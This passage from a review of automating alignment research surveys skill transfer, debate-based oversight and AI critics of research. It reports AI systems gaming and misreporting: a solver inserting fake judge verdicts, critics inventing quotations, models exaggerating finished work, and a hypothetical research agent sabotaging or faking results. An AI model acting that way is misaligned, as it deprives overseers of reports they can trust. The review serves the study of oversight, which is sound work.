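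More recent studies have looked at transfer between different kinds of task. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 reasoning models. Most of the models that did well at maths had not made similar gains on other kinds of task.

To find out why, they trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems in different ways. One copy learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Two others learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 45.7% to 53.2%. Imitation lowered it to 21.1% for one copy and 29.0% for the other.

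The improvement from reinforcement learning was uneven across tests. Huan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in maths. The result was about 29%, but it would be about 5% without one test, on which the model's score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. All the tests had answer keys, so the study didn't measure transfer to work that people struggle to judge.

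Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer by including open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward. Some copies received a reward when their final answer matched the known one. For others, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses without access to the right answer. Another AI model judged the conversations.

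| Training prompts | Reward | Maths score (%) | Coding score (%) | Open-ended chat score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Correct answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Several subjects | Correct answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

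Some skills clearly carried over. Training on maths greatly improved coding, although the prompts included almost no programming. It also raised the model's score on AIME, a set of difficult maths exams, from 7.7% to 14.3%, a small example of easy-to-hard generalization. The chat score rose too, but only to about half of what training on chat achieved. The pattern was the same with a larger model and a different AI judge.

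These results give only limited support to Amodei's argument about breadth. Training on several subjects instead of maths alone raised the chat score by about 5 points when the reward depended on correct answers. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions from several subjects, scored only 30.3. However, these were small models trained mostly on science and technology questions, while companies train much larger models on a far wider range of tasks.

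The most effective method is also the hardest to apply to alignment research. It used a reward model based on people's preferences, which are a reasonable guide to whether a chat answer is helpful. On hard-to-supervise research, these preferences may favour work that is convincing but wrong.

### Rubrics and research taste

Developers could also try to make more tasks checkable. Leike suggests writing a rubric, a list of criteria for good work, and training a system to meet it. People would revise the rubric whenever the system scored well with bad work, until the rubric was so hard to exploit that the system produced something interesting.

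A rubric for an honesty experiment might require a suitable comparison and a check that the model can't recognise the test. An AI judge can apply these criteria fairly easily, but a rubric can only cover problems that someone has already thought of. For example, nobody could have written the second criterion without knowing that models can recognise tests. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) proposes turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark, but someone or something still has to decide which option is right.

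The study by Kirgis and colleagues shows how a system can respond to criticism without improving its research. Their agents sent drafts to an AI reviewer that used a conference review form, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The reviewer raised many of the same problems as the human experts, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the research. Both of the agents' papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

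Leike also suggests creating training examples of good "research taste", meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. He doesn't say where the examples would come from, but working alignment researchers are an obvious source. They could record which of several experiments they would run and why, and a model could learn to make similar choices.

This approach would depend less on transfer because it would train a system on the true task. But Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of the work developers want and few experts who can give feedback. A model that imitates those experts may also learn the mistakes they share. In the maths experiment by Huan and colleagues, the copies that learned by imitation got worse at other tasks, so developers would need to check that training in research taste did not have a similar effect.

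### Progress on hard fuzzy tasks

Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers worked for much of 2025 on improving AI systems' performance on hard fuzzy tasks, but Leike wrote in January 2026 that they hadn't made much progress.

Leike does not know why, but his best guess is that reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels. If a quick impression is as accurate as careful thought, a method that helps a model think more carefully will not raise its score. The same method might still help with alignment research, where careful thought probably matters more. If he is right, the researchers need better test tasks before they can tell whether their methods work. It is also possible that the methods don't work.

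Leike remains optimistic, partly because he thinks an AI researcher could do a lot without good taste. He also reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses. This shows the models can suggest ideas experts like, but a short interview does not test whether they can recognise when one of those ideas has failed.

METR's results from November 2026 are also mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff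 considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evaluation-design task is especially relevant because it closely resembles the true task that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Models that had become very good at coding still could not design evaluations to METR's satisfaction.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Such a gap can grow even if models improve at both. For example, if success rates rose from 50% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 10% to 20% on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 40 to 70 percentage points.

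The evidence that the gap is growing is thin, though. Kapoor and colleagues point to the two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a study that all three helped write. Two papers can show that agents had trouble with open-ended research in the summer of 2026, but not whether the gap had widened over the previous year. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which would provide better evidence.

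There are also signs of a gap in ordinary use. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience, but we might expect this behavior if models had learned to make work look good wherever nobody could check it properly.

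### Testing on completed research

Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to compare training proxies using research that people have already finished. Such projects include many difficult judgements, and researchers now know how they turned out. The test would have four steps:

1. Choose a model and collect research problems that people solved after its training data ends, so that it can't have memorised the results.
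2. Train copies of the model on different proxies. One copy might practise predicting the results of honesty tests, and another might practise finding errors in experiments.
3. Have each copy work on the research problems without access to the published solutions.
4. Compare the copies' work with what the researchers found, and see which proxy helped most.

Using an older model would make more finished projects available, because more research has appeared since its training data ended. But an older model is less capable, and a proxy that helps it might not help a newer one.

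Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a partly completed project and comparing how well it continues the work with how well people do. This would test the kind of mid-project decisions that finished papers often leave out.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a similar test but did not compare training methods. The original papers were still unpublished, so the agents could have internet access without being able to look up the results.

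According to the records of those runs, the agents started with hypotheses similar to those of the original researchers but rejected promising ideas after small, weak experiments. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither spent even half of its Claude budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same kinds of mistake.

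Comparing training proxies reliably would take many such projects, and each needs experts who can spend days reviewing the results. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers for this reason. The original findings may also be wrong, in which case an agent could lose marks for disagreeing with them. And people were able to evaluate all of these completed projects, so a proxy that works on them might still fail on research that people cannot judge.

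## Can debate help people judge AI-written research?

Developers need to get better at judging hard-to-supervise research before they can tell whether a skill has carried over to it. Debate is the best-studied way to improve their judgment. Two AI systems argue about a piece of work, and a person who could not assess the whole work decides a much smaller question. Experiments show that debate helps in some settings, mostly on questions with known answers.

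### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues set out a game with simple rules:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true thing.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so training teaches each system to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, it gives up. The systems haven't listed everything that matters about the two places, and the judge only has to decide whether the claim about the express service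 is true.

Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to explain why one line of argument can be enough. An amateur watching two professionals cannot evaluate their moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. Similarly, an answer that survives the best attack a strong opponent can find would probably survive weaker ones too.

Irving and colleagues also studied an idealised debate, in which the debaters play perfectly and the judge can do only quick calculations. They proved that such a debate can settle any question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. Without a debate, the same judge could confirm only answers that come with a short proof. The researchers call this an analogy, since neither people nor AI systems meet those conditions.

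Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. But this helps only if the judge recognises the flaw when it is pointed out and isn't distracted by a confident or elaborate reply. The judge must also be able to check the evidence. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is of little use if the judge never sees the coin.

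### Debating whether a model is honest

The hypothetical honesty experiment described earlier shows how debate might work for research. An AI agent has concluded that a new kind of training made a model much more honest. The judge does not have time to read all 1,000 test scenarios. One debater defends the conclusion and another attacks it.

The attacker challenges the weakest step, the assumption that the model behaves the same way outside tests. The defender replies that the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentions being tested. The attacker answers that 800 of the 1,000 scenarios end with the same odd sentence, and that the model admits every mistake in those but only 75% of its mistakes in the other 200. The judge can now check whether the sentence is there and whether the percentages are right. If both hold, the agent's conclusion is in doubt, and the judge has learned this without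 reading most of the experiment.

The debate might not produce such a clear result. The defender could accept the figures but argue that the 200 remaining scenarios are a poor guide to ordinary use, and counting scenarios would not settle that. The attacker might also fail to notice the odd sentence, especially if it runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the scenarios.

### Flaws that neither side can find

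A dishonest debater can win by breaking an easy question into hard ones. The result is an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it. The problem appeared without prompting in early debate experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

The standard example is a very large number made by multiplying two primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is, and divides the claim into ten parts, saying that the number has no factors in the first tenth of the possible range, none in the second tenth, and so on. At least one part is false, but finding out which would mean finding a factor, and no known method does that quickly. The honest opponent has to guess which part to challenge, and loses if it guesses wrong.

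Research claims could have the same structure. Suppose a paper argues that a model is honest in each of 1,000 kinds of conversation. An opponent may have good general reasons to doubt this without knowing in which kind of conversation the model would lie.

In the original theory, the honest debater could need an impossibly large amount of computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount, even against an opponent with far more. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. For a large piece of software, that would mean documentation explaining how and why every part works.

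### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a version in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, makes a claim. The other, the estimator, says how likely the claim is to be true. They then repeat these steps:

1. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
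3. The prover earns a reward if these probabilities conflict with the estimator's previous answer in the direction the prover predicted.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they break that down in turn.

At the last level, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The rewards grow each round, so an honest prover who catches the estimator in an error in a late round gains more than it lost earlier.

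Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true, while also saying that one is certainly false. The subclaim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator's figure is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

An honest prover can be sure of winning under three conditions:

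- The claim breaks down, level by level, into pieces that people judge correctly.
- The prover knows the right answers to the subclaims.
- The argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

An argument is stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps, one wrong step is enough to invalidate the conclusion, so ρ can be as high as 10. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence better than long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that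 a computer could check mathematical subclaims separately.

Stability also affects how many debates are needed for training. If a debate has five levels with ten subclaims each, an opponent that challenges subclaims at random will find a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With a ρ of 4, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after something like 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates.

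The estimator protects against a dishonest prover even when arguments are unstable. But if the only available argument for a claim is unstable, the estimator can defeat it whether the claim is true or false, so people could not use the method to confirm true claims of that kind.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists if it can use somewhat more computing power than the prover. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers, so developers could not run it and would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator. The computing power that the proof allows the estimator grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so the problem of recombining correlated probabilities from a large body of research remains. A July 2026 revision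 corrected an error in how the main theorem defined stability.

### Experiments with AI judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested debates in which two models argued for different answers to a question about a text that the judges could not see. Debate made the judges more accurate, and training or selecting the debaters to be more persuasive increased accuracy further. Part of the benefit probably came from the debaters quoting the text. People reviewing AI-written research, by contrast, usually have the paper and the data but lack the time or skill to assess them.

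In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks in maths, coding, logic and images. Debate beat "consultancy" on every task. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

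*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic either agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

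| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In both cases, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check for both problems before relying on a debate. Letting the two sides answer each other made no difference, so a single criticism provided nearly all the benefit.

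*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often debate and three other forms of oversight would succeed when the system being overseen is much more capable than its overseer. It modelled oversight as a contest between players with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. When the stronger system's general rating was 400 points higher, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The four games are too different for a fair ranking of oversight methods, but even a 51.7% chance is little use to a company that needs oversight to succeed at every stage of a bootstrapping plan.

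### Training systems to debate

These experiments leave out training against the judge, which is important because it gives a system time to learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on difficult maths problems, with a smaller, fixed Gemini model judging its solutions. In some runs, the larger model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

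Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own verdict, and it did so in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near that peak. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

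The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it earned more reward by finding fault. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. The judge became more reliable when the solver could reply, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. This somewhat supports the idea that a debater can expose a lie, but it does not show that honest argument is the easiest way to win. Kenton and colleagues call moving to tasks without checkable answers the most critical open question.

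### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests debate on statements closer to research claims. Across its five experiments, 507 people judged statements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms made from mirror-image molecules). In the basic version, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

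Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while people who questioned a single AI advocate did not improve. Random guessing would score 50%, so debate left participants only a little better than chance. They started below chance partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. Combining several people's votes raised accuracy to 62.5%. When people were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident.

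Accuracy of 58% might be enough to train a system if the judges' mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of debates. But it is far too low for deciding whether to trust a particular paper. The statements were also facts an expert could look up, unlike the meaning of a new experiment.

Persuasive tricks can make people judge debates less accurately. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read a debate and were then asked to identify the culprit in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to an early piece of information. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

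The design probably exaggerates the danger. Liu and colleagues used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and they left the other side's statements unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the trick. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and training might uncover more effective tricks.

Truth may also be less persuasive when people know little about a subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI systems were about equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims to people who were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive only to people already confident of the truth. Each conversation involved only one AI system, so there was no opponent to refute false claims, but reviewers of unfamiliar research are likely to be unsure too.

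Some researchers are trying other kinds of discussion. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two expert models work together to resolve a disagreement instead of defending fixed positions. This only works if the models disagree, so it would miss a mistake they both make. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an automated research system in which an "optimist", a "skeptic" and a "methodologist" discuss the results of each experiment, and another AI agent then combines their views. The discussion may catch errors, but it does not give a human judge a small question to decide.

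### A safety case for an AI researcher

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. The most detailed account of how a company might use debate for automated research is a hypothetical one, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025).

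In one hypothetical setup, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours, and it sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the system discusses research ideas with staff but cannot run code.

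The argument that this arrangement is safe has four main claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent stays that way in use, because debates about its work continue to train it.
4. The few mistakes that remain cannot cause a disaster.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to sabotage a project. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad. Those ten bad actions would be harmless if effective sabotage took 100, but one misleading interpretation in the final paper might be enough. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a specially trained checker to debate the paper several times, and would use the paper only if it passed every time. This would catch some errors that slip through by chance, but would help much less with an error that fools the judge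 in the same way in every debate.

They say plainly that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and list several gaps:

- The agent might deliberately avoid certain good arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. There is no reliable way to rule this out.
- Human judges, and the AI models that would stand in for them in most debates, may make systematic mistakes.
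- Many important questions may have no stable argument for the right answer.
- Some knowledge may not fit into a step-by-step argument. A researcher's sense of which project is promising may come from long experience.
- A debater could use one word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and the judge might see only one part.
- The argument works only where a few mistakes are tolerable, which probably excludes the most dangerous systems.
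- An agent that answers questions truthfully might still not act as its developers intend.

The sketch also leaves out questions that involve value judgements. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment safety cases, unlike safety engineering in other industries, rarely consider how to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### Subclaims that remain judgement calls

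Even when debaters are honest, breaking down a question may not produce parts that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next AI agent is scheming. The debaters could agree about every number in the experiment, and the judge would still have to decide how relevant it is. Existing methods require that one person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree on a question like this.

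Debate could still be useful if the remaining questions are easier to judge than the original one. No one knows whether that is true of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this much as in the sandwiching experiments described earlier, by having non-experts make judgements with and without the help of a debate and comparing both sets of judgements to experts' verdicts.

Suppose non-experts agree with an expert panel's verdict on 55% of papers working alone and 73% after a debate, while individual experts agree with it on 91%. Debate has then closed half of the gap between non-experts and experts. A fair test would also give some non-experts the same amount of time without a debate, and would use debaters trained to win, since untrained debaters may not find the judges' weaknesses.

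Bowman and colleagues used a similar design with exam questions, which have an answer key. Research doesn't, so the test has to rely on the experts' verdicts, and their disagreements limit what it can measure. If experts agreed with the panel on only 60% of papers, only five points would separate them from the unaided non-experts. Researchers could restrict the test to papers on which experts agree, but they would learn little about how debate performs on disputed papers.

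## Can AI critics find the flaws in AI-written research?

Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit of a debate. In critique, an oversight method that uses only the criticism, one AI model points out flaws in a piece of work, and a person or another model decides which are real. Some automated research already includes such a check. In the August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a monitor had to approve the agents' code before they could train a model.

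The best AI critics now find most of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers to test them. They also raise false alarms, and few of these tests cover the mistakes that matter most in alignment research, such as leaving out a comparison that would have ruled out another explanation.

### Why researchers plant errors

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gave the example of a large program with a subtle bug. A reviewer might never find the bug alone, but can check it fairly easily once a model points out the faulty line and an input that makes the program fail.

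Measuring whether critics help with real work is harder, because nobody has a full list of the work's flaws. Leike recommended that researchers plant a flaw in a real answer and show each reviewer either the original or the altered version. Some reviewers, chosen at random, get help from an AI critic. If they find the planted flaw more often than the others do, the critic is useful. A member of his audience pointed out that an edit may leave traces, such as a change of style, so a critic could learn to spot tampering instead of mistakes.

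### OpenAI's critic for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors for training as well as testing. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that reviewed short programs written by ChatGPT. They trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
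2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or included invented bugs and trivial complaints.
3. The researchers used the contractors' overall ratings to train the critic with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Planted bugs gave raters something definite to look for. When McAleese and colleagues left the bugs out, raters agreed with one another less and the resulting critics were much worse.

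CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On bugs ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that it seriously lowered the answer's quality. Second raters working without a critique lowered their ratings that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in the critic's favor, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some raters may have trusted it too readily.

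People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. These teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than the critiques people wrote alone. The people on the teams mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own, so they mainly helped by filtering out bad criticism.

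### Why critics invent flaws

A critic's reward often depends on whether it convinces someone. Suppose 10% of papers are flawed, and a judge who hears a plausible but false criticism rejects a sound paper 30% of the time. If a critic gets one point for each rejection, it can get at most 10 points per 100 papers by criticising only the flawed ones, but it can get 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 points by criticising every paper. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate training had a similar incentive, and it invented quotations when the judge was weak.

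Planted errors only partly solve this problem. They show whether a critic found a particular flaw, but a critic can find it by listing everything that might be wrong. McAleese and colleagues noticed that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They could adjust the balance between real and invented bugs by generating many critiques and changing how strongly they favoured longer lists when choosing among them, but they did not know which balance would be best for training.

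Developers can also penalise a critic for complaining about sound work, if they have work that they know to be sound.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose a critic reviews 100 papers, 10 of which are seriously flawed. If it has 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, it flags 8 of the flawed papers and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of the 26 flagged papers, or 31%, are seriously flawed.

The critic is still useful. Reviewers can start with the 26 flagged papers instead of all 100, and an unflagged paper has a 2.7% chance (2 in 74) of being flawed, down from 10% before the critic's review. But a company that read only the flagged papers would miss two serious flaws, either of which could affect its safety assessment.

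*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both rates on scientific code written by an AI model. An auditor model from another company read each program without seeing the tests scientists had written for it. The table shows how critics with different rates would do on the 100 papers.

| Critic | Flawed papers flagged (of 10) | Sound papers flagged (of 90) | Share of alarms that are true |
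|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example: 80% recall, 20% false alarms | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Stricter invented example: 60% recall, 5% false alarms | 6 | 4.5 | 57% |
| Dong's auditor, one reading: 61.7% recall, 19.8% false alarms | 6.2 | 17.8 | 26% |
| Dong's auditor, eight readings: 72.8% recall, 36.0% false alarms | 7.3 | 32.4 | 18% |

When the auditor read the code eight times and any objection counted, it found more of the faulty programs but nearly doubled the false alarms. How the task was described to the auditor had an even larger effect. When Dong first described the whole scientific problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because a program meant to do one step did not solve the whole problem. Naming the step reduced this to 36.0%. Some of the remaining alarms may have been justified, since some of the scientists' tests were too weak or contradicted the instructions.

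### Errors in scientific papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 real errors from 83 papers, all serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model tested found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error.

Newer systems do much better on at least part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) reports results on 29 SPOT errors from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading. Google's tool, which uses the same model to review a paper in sections and spends more computing power on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with the original score, because the test included only errors in equations and proofs and used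 a more flexible grader. It also did not measure how many false alarms each system raised.

Other researchers plant errors so that they can test more systems and more kinds of mistake. The FLAWS benchmark, by Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, has 713 examples in which the error undermines one of a paper's main claims. Three tests from 2026 compared complete review systems:

- Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, planted 783 errors in AI papers. Their system found 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt.
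- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered eight fields. The best system, which checks one passage at a time against a running summary of the paper, found 71.6% with GPT-5.5.
- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent papers. The best result was 81.1% for machine learning papers and 70.6% for astrophysics.

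Human reviewers miss more errors than one might expect. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. These errors differed from the ones used to test AI critics, so the study does not show that AI critics are better in general.

The scores also depend heavily on instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, a coding agent, either a one-sentence request for a review or detailed directions. The detailed directions raised its score on machine learning papers from 34.4% to 73.3%. In the astrophysics trial, the agent given the short request wrote no programs to check calculations, although it had the tools to do so.

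The same study shows why an overall false-alarm rate can mislead. For most systems, less than 10% of the criticisms of unaltered papers were clearly false. But 30% of the criticisms of the mathematics in astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those in machine learning papers. A reader who trusted all of a critic's comments equally would waste a lot of time on false criticisms of the mathematics.

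### AI reviews at real conferences

Biswas and colleagues ran the largest trial, at the AAAI-26 artificial intelligence conference. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. The AI reviews gave no scores, cost less than $1 each and took less than a day to produce.

In a voluntary survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, and lower on the other three. They complained that the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, but 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

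Google gave its tool to authors before they submitted papers to two other conferences. At ICML, a machine learning conference, 35% of the 733 authors who answered a survey said it had found a significant theoretical error, and 31% ran new experiments because of its comments. Only 65% thought its feedback was mostly or entirely factual, though Jayaram and colleagues consider this encouraging.

AI critics can also improve human reviews. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised trial at another conference, ICLR, that offered AI feedback on 20,000 reviews. About 27% of reviewers revised theirs, and judges found the revised reviews more informative.

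### Fabricated results and faulty data

Dong also tested whether critics can catch made-up results. An ordinary program compared the numbers in each report with the results file and the record of the run. It flagged all 49 reports where the three disagreed, but none of the 25 where all three contained the same wrong result. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases.

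In a test on scientific data, a program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items and the AI auditor flagged 65. Together they caught 112, so each found problems the other missed. The auditor also found real defects in items that Dong had prepared as faultless examples. Penalising a critic for false alarms without first checking the supposedly sound work may therefore teach it to ignore real errors.

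Dong's code came from general programming and scientific problems. Code for alignment experiments may be harder to audit, because the auditor has to know what the experiment is supposed to measure. In the general programming test, three families of auditor all missed the same 57 of 110 faulty programs. Two AI raters later judged that the written instructions for 44 of these did not specify the correct behaviour.

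### Shared blind spots

A critic may miss a flaw for the same reason that the author made it. In Dong's scientific code test, the model that wrote the programs had a recall 46.9 percentage points lower on the faulty ones than the other company's auditor. This doesn't prove that models overlook their own mistakes, since the two models also differed in ability and settings, and the model that wrote the code flagged fewer correct programs too.

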